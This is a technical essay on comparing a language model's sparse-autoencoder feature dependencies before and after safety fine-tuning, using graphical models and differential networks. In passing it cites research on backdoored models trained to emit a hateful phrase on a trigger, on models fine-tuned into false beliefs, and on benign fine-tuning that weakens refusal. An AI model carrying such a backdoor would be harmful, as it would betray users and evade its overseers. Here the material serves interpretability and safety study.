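# Comparing feature dependencies before and after safety fine-tuning with graphical models

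## What conditional dependence is and what a changed dependency means

A graphical model is a diagram of the direct statistical relations among a set of measured variables. Each variable is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if they remain dependent after accounting for all the other measured variables. Biologists use these diagrams to compare conditions, such as gene activity in two subtypes of breast cancer. They call the set of edges that differ a differential network. The same diagrams can be used to compare a language model before and after its developers train it to refuse harmful requests, with numbers inside the language model as the variables.

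A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron takes a value, called its activation, on each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features match a concept a person can name, such as Chinese text. A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model behave more safely, for example by refusing harmful requests. The base checkpoint is saved before this training and the tuned checkpoint after it.

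### From covariance to an edge

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Correlation is a poor guide to direct relations, because two variables can correlate when their only link is that both are related to a third. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues, 2016) gives a hypothetical example with fatigue, insomnia and the ability to concentrate. Insomnia and concentration correlate at −0.08, but fatigue fully explains this relation, so it disappears among people who are equally tired.

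Partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after one removes the linear effect of all the others. One way to compute it is to regress each of the two on everything else and correlate what the regressions leave unexplained. There is a shortcut that handles all pairs at once. Collect the variances and covariances in a matrix Σ and invert it. The result, Ω, is the precision matrix, and the partial correlation of variables i and j is

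−Ω_ij / √(Ω_ii Ω_jj).

So a partial correlation is zero exactly when the corresponding precision entry is zero.

For Gaussian data, a zero entry has the stronger meaning that the two variables are independent given all the others. The density of a Gaussian vector x with mean zero is proportional to exp(−½ xᵀΩx). In the expanded exponent, each pair of variables contributes one cross term, −Ω_ij x_i x_j. If the entry for A and C is zero, no term contains both of them. With every other variable held fixed, the density is then the product of a factor that depends only on A and one that depends only on C, so A and C are independent. The Gaussian graphical model is the graph with an edge wherever Ω has a non-zero off-diagonal entry. Statisticians have looked for those zeros since the 1970s, when Arthur Dempster named the problem "covariance selection" (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, *Topology Identification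 and Inference over Graphs*, 2025).

When the data aren't Gaussian, a missing edge guarantees only that two variables have no conditional correlation, as Zhao, Ottinger and colleagues point out in *Network Differential Connectivity Analysis* (2019). For example, a feature that becomes active whenever another is unusually high or unusually low may depend heavily on it yet have no linear relation to it. This caveat matters more here than in most applications because SAE features are zero on most tokens, which makes their distributions far from Gaussian.

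### A chain of three features

In a simple example, three features each have variance 1. Feature A is active when a text mentions explosives, B when a request is dangerous, and C when numbered instructions are about to follow. (These labels are invented for illustration.) At the base checkpoint, A and B correlate at 0.6, as do B and C, and A is related to C only through B. The correlation between A and C is therefore the product of the other two, 0.36. A and C share no edge in the graph because the A–C entry in the inverse of their correlation matrix is exactly zero.

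Now let safety fine-tuning lower the B–C correlation to 0.3 and leave the A–B correlation alone.

| Pair | Correlation, base → tuned | Precision entry, base → tuned | Partial correlation, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.60 → 0.60 | −0.94 → −0.94 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| B–C | 0.60 → 0.30 | −0.94 → −0.33 | 0.51 → 0.24 |
| A–C | 0.36 → 0.18 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Comparing correlations shows two changed pairs, B–C and A–C, both halved. Comparing precision entries locates the change on B–C, where it happened, and this is the main advantage of working with conditional dependence. *Differential Network Analysis* (Shojaie, 2020) uses a similar triple, with links of 0.8 and an indirect correlation of 0.64, to show that more data will not correct the correlation network. The indirect correlation is real, so a larger sample only increases confidence in the wrong edge.

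In the A–B row, the precision entry stays the same while the partial correlation rises by 0.07, although nothing changed between A and B. Epskamp and colleagues show that, apart from its sign, a precision entry is a regression coefficient divided by the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. In a regression of B on A and C, the coefficient on A is 0.44 and the unexplained variance is 0.47 at the base checkpoint, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 at the tuned checkpoint. Both ratios come to 0.94, so the precision entry doesn't change. The partial correlation divides that entry by the square roots of the diagonal entries for A and B, and it rises because the diagonal entry for B falls from 2.13 to 1.66. Roughly, C used to predict B fairly well, so controlling for C removed part of the variation that B shares with A. After fine-tuning, C predicts B less well, so controlling for it removes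 less of that variation.

Comparing precision entries also has a weakness, because they depend on the scale of the variables. If fine-tuning doubled every activation of A and changed nothing else, the A–B precision entry would change from −0.94 at the base checkpoint to −0.47, while the partial correlation would stay the same.

### Three definitions of a differential network

"The edges that differ" is therefore ambiguous. *Methods for differential network estimation* (Plaksienko, Thoresen and Djordjilović, 2024) gives the three common definitions of the phrase. In what follows, Ω¹ and Ω² are the precision matrices of the two checkpoints.

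- Difference in value: the pair i, j belongs to the differential network if Ω¹_ij ≠ Ω²_ij.
- Difference in sign: the pair belongs if one entry is positive, negative or zero and the other is not the same.
- Difference in presence (the literature often writes "support"): the pair belongs if exactly one of the two entries is zero.

The three definitions are nested. An edge that appears or vanishes also changes sign, because zero counts as a sign here, and any change of sign is a change of value. In the chain, B–C differs only in value. If the value definition is applied to partial correlations, A–B differs too. Halving a single link therefore yields a differential network with no edges, one edge or two, depending on a choice that an analyst may make without noticing when picking a software package. All but one of the methods that Plaksienko and colleagues compare target a difference in value.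 Of these, some test precision entries and one tests partial correlations.

Zhao and colleagues argue that tests of value are misleading when the question is about structure. In their example, variable 1 influences variables 2 and 3, and 2 influences 3, so every pair has an edge, and every off-diagonal precision entry is 0.5. In the second population, variable 3 is disconnected from the other two and the relation between 1 and 2 is unchanged, but the precision entry for 1 and 2 drops to 0.25. This is because disconnecting variable 3 subtracts the product of its two entries divided by its own diagonal entry, 0.5 × 0.5 / 1, from the entry for 1 and 2. The chain avoided this change only because A and C had no edge, which made that product zero. The partial correlation between 1 and 2 also changes, from −0.5 to −0.33. Zhao and colleagues also simulated larger networks, where an existing permutation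 test of values flagged nodes whose neighbours had not changed at rates between 92 and 99.8 per cent over sample sizes from 100 to 800.

That is a strong argument if the question is which links exist, but for fine-tuning that is probably not the only question. Training starts from the base weights, so it seems more likely to strengthen or weaken a link than to create or remove one, and the presence definition would miss the halved B–C link. Presence is also hard to establish. Shojaie notes that an edge may be detectable in only one condition because the estimate in the other was too noisy, and that methods that compare values can have more power. A sensible report would give changes in value first, check them against both precision entries and partial correlations, and separately mark any edge that appears or disappears. The presence definition extends easily to more than two checkpoints.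 *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026) defines an edge as differential if at least one condition has it and at least one lacks it.

### What an edge is not

An edge is a statistical relation over a chosen set of prompts. Changing the prompts can change the edges even when the weights stay the same. If every prompt in the set is dangerous, feature B hardly varies, so its relation to C is hard to detect at either checkpoint.

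Neuroscientists often face this problem because they have recordings of activity but no wiring diagram. They distinguish "functional" networks, built from correlations, from "structural" ones, built from anatomy. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) stress in *Introduction to correlation networks* that an edge in a functional network does not imply one in the structural network. In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated cultures of 512 neurons with known wiring, varied the background noise and the strength of the excitatory connections, and tried to recover the wiring from the activity. Instead of partial correlation, they measured how much one neuron's past helps predict another's future. How much of the wiring they recovered depended on the kind of activity, so an apparent change in connectivity can come from a change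 in activity while the wiring stays fixed. Similarly, a change of prompts could alter the measured dependencies between a language model's features while the model itself stays the same.

An edge in the graph is also different from a weight between features in the model. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a one-layer model in which the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Such weights arise because the model represents many features in few dimensions. In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found many feature pairs with a weight between them that were never active together across millions of tokens. Any dependence measured between two such features reflects which texts each is active on, and the weight contributes nothing to it.

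An edge doesn't show the direction of causation. The same chain linking A to B and B to C appears whether A acts on B and B on C, C acts on B and B on A, or B acts on both A and C. Epskamp and colleagues also list two ways an edge can arise between variables that have no causal link.

A common effect can change the edge between two features. Suppose features X and Y vary independently with variance 1, and a later feature Z is their sum plus noise of variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of zero, but their partial correlation given Z is −0.5, because for a given value of Z, a low X makes a high Y more likely. If fine-tuning doubled the influence of both on Z, the partial correlation would become −0.8, and an analyst would report a changed edge between X and Y even though their relation to each other had not changed.

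The other is an unmeasured cause. If the network omits B from the chain above, A and C acquire an edge of 0.36, which fine-tuning appears to halve. Such omissions are normal because an SAE dictionary holds thousands of features and a network can include only some of them.

Measuring every variable would not guarantee that the inferred dependencies are correct either. The Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that wiring inferred from the activity of strongly recurrent networks remains biased even with unlimited data from every neuron. The lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes this bias to a mismatch between the statistical model and the system that generated the data, and reports that the typical error is inferring too many connections. Transformers are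 a different kind of system, but a Gaussian model of their activations is also mismatched.

Some graphs of language models have edges that describe the computation. Ameisen and colleagues build one for a single prompt. With the attention patterns held fixed, the edge from one feature to another is the source's activation times the weight that leads to the target. The researchers then perturb features to see whether the others respond as the graph predicts. Such an edge can be large for a feature that is equally active on every prompt. In a statistical network that feature has no edges, because a constant has zero covariance with every other variable. The statistical network describes which features vary together over many prompts, and a causal reading of it needs an intervention on the model.

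### What a changed edge could add to a list of changed features

The usual way to compare two checkpoints is to rank features by how much their activity changed. In the chain, this ranking would show no change, because all three features have the same variance at both checkpoints and can be given the same means. Yet the link between danger and instructions is half as strong at the later checkpoint. Masuda and colleagues report the same pattern in genetics, where changes in how genes vary together often reveal what changes in their individual activity do not.

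Distinguishing the two kinds of change can also help explain a behaviour, such as why a tuned model refuses more often. If its refusal feature has shifted upward by the same amount on every prompt, the mean changes but the covariances do not, so the feature appears on the list and the differential network is empty. If refusal has instead come to depend more closely on whether the request is harmful, we would expect a stronger edge between the refusal and harmfulness features. A developer worried about needless refusals would want to know which change happened.

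Fine-tuning that damages safety provides some evidence that such changes occur. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers (probes) to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on ordinary data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had fallen to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in those 84 models, compared with 87 per cent in the models that still refused. The information about harm was still present at the end of the request, but less of it reached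 the point where the answer starts.

Cao and colleagues knew which concept to look for and at which two positions. They also measured what the model's states contain, not what the model uses. Published networks of SAE features map relations among features more widely, though the one in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses plain correlations. The hope is that a differential network can find the weakened link among thousands of candidate pairs without researchers having to guess it beforehand.

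## Choosing features and prompts that can be compared across checkpoints

A differential network compares the relation between nodes 17 and 42 at the base and tuned checkpoints. That only makes sense if node 17 is the same variable at both checkpoints. If it isn't, its edges will differ even where fine-tuning didn't change the dependencies.

### Neurons and coordinates

The simplest features to compare are numbers the model already computes, such as the activations of its neurons, which are the hidden units in each transformer layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). Fine-tuning starts from the base checkpoint's weights, so neuron 17 in the tuned checkpoint corresponds to neuron 17 in the base checkpoint without any matching. If that neuron responds to different inputs after tuning, the model has really changed. However, a changed edge between two neurons is hard to interpret because most neurons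 respond to several concepts.

The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Its coordinates also keep the same indices through fine-tuning, but they are even harder to interpret because concepts tend to lie along directions that combine many coordinates. Rotating the axes would change every entry of the precision matrix without changing the information in the vector.

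SAE features are easier to interpret, but they put a second network between the model and the measurement. For each feature, the SAE's encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold. The decoder holds one direction per feature and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's activation. An analyst can train one SAE for each checkpoint and match the features afterwards, apply a single frozen SAE to both, or train a joint dictionary called a crosscoder.

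### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

Separately trained SAEs learn partly different features even when the model hasn't changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Under the best one-to-one matching, only 42 per cent of features had a close counterpart. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. The rate evidently depends on the model and the dictionary, but at either rate,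 a quarter or more of the nodes would lack a partner even without fine-tuning.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can share a decoder direction and never be active on the same token. They also prove that features with perpendicular directions can have perfectly proportional activations. The first case arises when one SAE splits a feature that another SAE represents as a single feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on a tenth of tokens and a neighbouring feature is active on exactly the same tokens, so their correlation is 1. If a second SAE splits the first feature into two, each active on half of those tokens, each half's correlation with the neighbour is 0.69. An analyst who matched the whole feature to one of its halves would report a weaker link with the neighbour.

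Stricter matching rules help with this. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which works with a vision model, recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output. But in a differential network, strict matching biases the nodes towards features that changed least, because features that fine-tuning altered are more likely to fail the match and be excluded.

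### One frozen dictionary

Using the same frozen SAE at both checkpoints avoids the need to match features, because each feature is the same weighted sum of activations with the same threshold. However, that sum may no longer measure the same concept after fine-tuning changes the activations.

Some evidence suggests that it usually does. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares two SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. One SAE was trained on the base model and the other on the instruction-tuned model. Inserting either into the instruction-tuned model had nearly the same effect at all six layers tested except the deepest. However, this comparison tests function and reconstruction, which is weaker than testing meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that baselines with a frozen encoder or decoder matched fully trained SAEs on the model's prediction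 loss, so a dictionary can preserve a model's behaviour without learning meaningful features.

The most detailed measurements come from Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model, each on a different task: logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 training examples each and the last only 50. Chopra used the SAEs Google had published for the starting model and kept them frozen. For each token in held-out examples from each task, Chopra computed the cosine similarity between the activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, then did the same for the SAE's feature activations. The table gives the averages at the end of training for the largest SAE, which has about 262,000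 features.

| Task | Activation vectors, layers 7 / 13 / 22 | SAE features, layers 7 / 13 / 22 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.992 / 0.960 | 0.874 / 0.830 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.993 / 0.968 | 0.894 / 0.909 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.996 / 0.980 | 0.898 / 0.883 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.949 / 0.957 / 0.873 |

After safety training, the layer 22 activations pointed in almost the same direction as before, but the feature activations had rotated by 45 degrees. Most of this rotation happened in the first 400 examples, by which point the feature cosine had fallen to 0.762.

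The contrast is a little less dramatic than it looks. If two vectors have equal length, a cosine of 0.980 puts them a fifth of that length apart, which is enough to push many features across their thresholds. Chopra did not test how far the feature cosine would fall after a random shift of the same size, so part of the drop may reflect how sensitive an SAE is to any disturbance. We also can't tell from a low cosine how many features moved. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that when a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was fine-tuned on mathematics, the shift was mainly in a small subset of SAE features.

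Chopra also looked for the main directions of the drift. For each token, subtract the activation vector before fine-tuning from the one after it, remove the average of these differences, and find the directions along which the remainder varies most. For WildJailbreak, the leading direction accounted for 89 per cent of the variance at layer 7 and 20 per cent at layer 22. The other three tasks showed the same contrast between early and late layers, with 68 to 79 per cent at layer 7 and 17 to 33 per cent at layer 22. (Drift along so few directions can change many correlations at once, a problem that needs its own treatment.)

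To see which features this drift affected, Chopra moved 500 of the original activations one standard deviation along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the most affected features into seven groups by their published descriptions. For WildJailbreak, only 2 of 30 features at layer 7 and none of 10 at layer 22 belonged to the safety group. The procedure lists ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these totals reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This difference doesn't justify Chopra's inference that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts early layers. Measured by the cosines in the table, safety training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

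The starting model also matters. Gemma 3 1B IT is already instruction-tuned (hence "IT"), so Chopra measured the effect of extra safety training on a chat model. Turning a purely pretrained model into one that refuses could move the activations much further, which would make a frozen SAE harder to trust.

### How drift passes for a changed dependency

When activations shift but the encoder stays fixed, the graph can gain or lose edges between features even though the underlying concepts are related as before. This can happen in two ways.

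The first is a tilt in a concept's direction. Suppose two concepts vary independently with variance 1, and each of two features measures one of them exactly at the base checkpoint. Fine-tuning then tilts the second concept's direction about 17 degrees towards the first's. The first feature's encoder now picks up the first concept plus 0.3 times the second, so the two features correlate at 0.29. If the two concepts make up 2% of the activation vector's squared length, the cosine between the old and new vectors stays above 0.999. The correlation comes only from the frozen SAE. The concepts are still independent, and later layers, which fine-tuning has also adjusted, may well keep them separate.

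Adding a constant to a feature's weighted sum on every token can change its covariances with other features if the feature is active only above a threshold. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of token, on which the weighted sums for two features are both 1.5, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the threshold is 1. Both features are active only on the first kind, so they correlate perfectly. If fine-tuning adds 0.3 to the second feature's sum on every token, that feature also becomes active on the second kind, and the correlation drops to 0.81.

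Repeating the analysis on the weighted sums before thresholding guards against the second problem but not the first. A better check for the first problem is to train another SAE on the tuned checkpoint, freeze it, and apply it to both checkpoints in the same way. If an edge between corresponding concepts changes in both analyses, the change is less likely to come from one encoder's fit to one checkpoint.

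The second SAE also covers concepts that the base dictionary lacks. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a search for features specific to a chat model. Running the chat model's activations through a base-model SAE produced features that were not interpretable, but an SAE trained on the chat model produced interpretable ones, as did an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations.

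### Crosscoders and the features they invent

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both checkpoints at once. For each token, the encoder combines the two checkpoints' activation vectors into a single set of feature activations, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint reconstructs its vector from that set. Each feature has one activation per token and two decoder directions, one per checkpoint. If a feature's base direction has close to zero length, the feature helps reconstruct only the tuned checkpoint's activations, and researchers have interpreted such features as concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

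A crosscoder learns one set of features for both checkpoints, so each node refers to the same feature in both. But if each feature has only one activation per token, shared by the two checkpoints, there is only one covariance matrix, and a differential network needs two. Some crosscoders compute a separate weighted sum for each checkpoint and average the two. An analyst could use those sums separately, but training fits only their average, so either sum may not measure the feature reliably by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

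The usual training penalty also produces features that falsely appear to belong to one model. For each feature, it adds the activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of the feature's directions in the two models. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this causes errors. If a concept contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, even though the base model still represents the concept. A concept present in both models can also be split into two features, one for each model, without increasing the penalty. With an activation of 2 and directions of length 1, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for one shared feature and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for two separate features.

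Minder and colleagues test whether a feature that looks chat-only is in fact specific to the chat model. They find the multiple of the feature's chat contribution that best fits the base activations, then divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat activations. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only failed a version of this test.

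Minder and colleagues replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text. A duplicate feature now takes up one of those places, which discourages duplication. To measure the effect, they added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. With the old penalty, the half that looked more chat-specific did no better than the other.

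Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed several concepts. Their explanation is that a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so when the dictionary is too small, an exclusive feature must cover more to be worth including. They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and cut the sparsity penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. Exclusive features then became about as sparse as shared ones. When they compared a model with a version trained to repeat a hateful phrase in response to a trigger, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

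Neither remedy reliably finds small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested the methods on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to show one narrow behaviour, such as a false belief about baking. A method succeeded if at least one of the features it found could control the behaviour. BatchTopK succeeded on four models and designated shared features on six. Their own version, which adds a training term for the difference between the two models' activations, succeeded on all ten. They also ran a null test of their version on two identical copies of a model. The base direction's share of the combined length should then be one half for every feature, and it stayed between 0.492 and 0.506.

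A dictionary trained to find differences is a doubtful source of nodes for this purpose, though. Also, in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' simulations, features that both models had came out as pairs of exclusive features, one for each model, when they were active on partly different inputs. A differential network is meant to detect changes in which features are active together, but such a change can split a shared feature this way and leave no common node to compare. A frozen SAE is probably the better default, and a crosscoder can be used to find concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary.

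### The prompts define the answer

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar last-token activations in each model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was high at every depth on web text, but much lower in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following. Their measure concerns relations among texts rather than features, but the choice of prompts matters for features too. A differential network estimated on web pages could be nearly empty even if the two checkpoints differ a great deal on the requests that fine-tuning targeted.

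The prompts should therefore include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary text as a control. Pooling these types can make unrelated features look linked. Suppose two features are uncorrelated within harmful prompts and within harmless ones, but the average of each is two standard deviations higher on the harmful half. In the pooled data they correlate at 0.5. If fine-tuning widens the gap to three standard deviations, the correlation rises to 0.69, and every pair of features that responds to harm in this way shows a stronger link. An analyst can avoid this by estimating a separate network for each type of prompt, subtracting each type's average, or making prompt type a node. In any case, the proportion of each prompt type should be the same for both checkpoints.

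Both checkpoints must also process identical text. If each writes its own answers, one may refuse while the other gives instructions, and the features will differ because the text differs. A fair design, suggested by Kassem and colleagues' training data, is to have the base model answer half the prompts and the tuned model answer the other half, then run both models on all of the answers. The text used to train the dictionary also matters, because an SAE is unlikely to have good features for situations that were rare in its training text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained its crosscoders on equal parts of web text and chat.

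Token positions also need careful selection. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, the gap between the base and chat models' predictions was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over whole responses. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were mainly active on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Averaging over every token would dilute these differences, and mixing template tokens with ordinary words would produce the same spurious correlations as mixing types of prompt. It is better to choose a few positions in advance, such as the last token of the request, the last token before the answer and the first ten tokens of the answer, and to analyse each separately. If the base checkpoint is purely pretrained, template tokens may be nearly meaningless to it, so a difference there could reflect unfamiliar formatting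 more than safety.

### Choosing a few hundred nodes

Comparing dependencies requires selecting a subset of features, because a dictionary of 262,000 features has about 34 billion pairs, while 300 features have 44,850. Selection is also needed because features are rarely active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, the features that reappeared in nearly every run were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average. If two such features were independent, they would be active together on about two tokens in 100,000, which is too few to estimate a dependency. Selected features therefore need a minimum activation frequency. This minimum should apply to the pooled data from both checkpoints, because requiring a feature to be common at each one would exclude any that fine-tuning switched off.

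Keeping the features whose activity changed most biases the result, because a feature that is usually zero cannot become active more often without its variance, and usually its covariances, changing too. The network would then consist of nodes picked for being likely to have changed edges, so the share of changed edges in it could not be generalized to the whole model. Picking pairs by their change in correlation and testing them on the same tokens is worse, since chance differences would be mistaken for real ones. Suvorikova and colleagues' confidence intervals assume that the features come from independent data. The same precaution works here, with one set of prompts for choosing nodes and a separate set for estimating edges.

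Several criteria for choosing features do not use the difference between checkpoints. One is how reliably a feature reappears across SAEs trained from different starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the features that almost never reappeared did little harm to reconstruction or prediction, even when they removed four times as many of them. Another is a feature's published description, which can be used to find the features for harm, refusal and instructions that motivate the study. Chopra found that few of the most affected features concerned safety, which is a reason to include other features as well. The set should include the features that correlate most with the targets in the pooled data, since leaving out a common cause creates false edges. It should also include a group of unrelated features with similar frequencies. If the edges among the unrelated features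 change as much as those among the targets, the activations have probably drifted generally.

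## When a network of direct dependencies is not well defined

An edge is meant to show whether two features are still related once all the others are known. That only makes sense if both features can still vary when the others are fixed. Activations often don't meet this condition, but the estimation software will usually return a graph anyway.

### Features that determine one another

Suppose features x₁ and x₂ vary independently with variance 1, and a third feature is their sum. The covariance matrix of the three features has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The third row is the sum of the first two, so the matrix is singular. It has no inverse, so there is no precision matrix from which to read edges.

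Whether two features share an edge also depends on which other features are included. On their own, x₁ and x₂ are unrelated. Given their sum, they are perfectly related, because when one rises the other must fall by the same amount. If x₁ − x₂ is added as a fourth feature, any two of the four determine the other two. Once two are known, the remaining pair is constant, and constants are independent of everything. The graph therefore has no edges, even though exact equations link the features. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) gives a general version of this example for discrete variables.

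The best-known condition that rules such cases out is a strictly positive probability density, which means roughly that every combination of values can occur. Boege explains that under this condition, if A is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then A is independent of X and Y together. Anyone who reads a node without edges as unrelated to the rest relies on this inference. It fails for three identical copies of one feature, where each pair is independent given the third. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) adds that the inference can fail when the variables have no joint density. Variables x₁, x₂ and their sum have no joint density because all their values lie on a plane.

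The usual estimator hides the problem. The graphical lasso chooses the precision matrix that maximises the Gaussian likelihood minus a penalty on the size of its entries. Banerjee, El Ghaoui and d'Aspremont (2007), in *Model Selection Through Sparse Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove that for any positive penalty there is exactly one solution and it is invertible, even if the covariance matrix is singular. Applied to x₁, x₂ and their sum, their version gives these partial correlations:

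| Penalty | x₁ and x₂ | Each of them and the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The data are the same in every row. The graph is a triangle when the penalty is below 0.25, a chain from 0.25 up to 1, and empty at 1. The precision entry between x₁ and the sum goes from −1 to −11 as the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.01. An analyst who tuned the penalty separately for each checkpoint could therefore find large differences between two identical checkpoints.

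### More features than dimensions

SAE features have this problem on a large scale. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, whose residual stream has 1,152 coordinates, and the smallest dictionary Chopra used has 16,384 features. Before thresholding, each feature is a weighted sum of the same 1,152 numbers plus a constant. The covariance matrix of those sums has rank at most 1,152, so at least 15,232 exact linear relations hold among them. Larger dictionaries make this worse, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes some with about a million features.

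The encoder's threshold repairs part of this. Consider three features that read the same number h and pass it on only if it reaches 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If h is equally often 0, 1, 2 and 3, the features take these values:

| h | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Before thresholding, all three features were copies of h. After thresholding, no feature is a linear combination of the other two, so the covariance matrix is invertible. The partial correlations are 0.87 between the first and second features, 0.19 between the first and third, and 0.22 between the second and third.

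Yet a single number, h, still determines all three features. Both the first feature, which equals h, and the second determine the third. Given either one, the third therefore doesn't depend on the other, and two of the three edges appear only because a linear model is fitted to a step. Similarly, however many features the full dictionary has, their possible values form a set of at most 1,152 dimensions, so most combinations of values can never occur. An invertible covariance matrix makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't make the density positive.

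Choosing a few hundred nodes avoids the strict singularity in most cases, since 300 weighted sums of 1,152 numbers are usually linearly independent. But in a network of that size, the variation left over after the regressions, which makes partial correlations possible, comes largely from features that the analyst left out, not from noise. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that a language model's activations are deterministic, so the same prompt run twice gives identical values. They treat what their regressions leave unexplained as the error of a linear approximation, together with the contributions of components they did not include.

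### What the missing nodes leave behind

Leaving out a common cause creates an edge between its effects, as the chain of three features showed. The Gaussian model gives the general form. Let K be the precision matrix of all the variables, and divide it into blocks for the observed variables (O), the hidden ones (H) and the links between them (OH). The exponent of the joint density is

−½ (x_Oᵀ K_O x_O + 2 x_Oᵀ K_OH x_H + x_Hᵀ K_H x_H).

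Completing the square in x_H and integrating over it removes the hidden variables. What remains is a Gaussian density for x_O with the precision matrix

K_O − K_OH K_H⁻¹ K_HO.

The first term is the network we want, with the hidden variables held fixed. The second is the effect of leaving those variables out. Its rank is at most the number of hidden variables, but its entries are usually all non-zero, so a few hidden variables can make a sparse graph dense.

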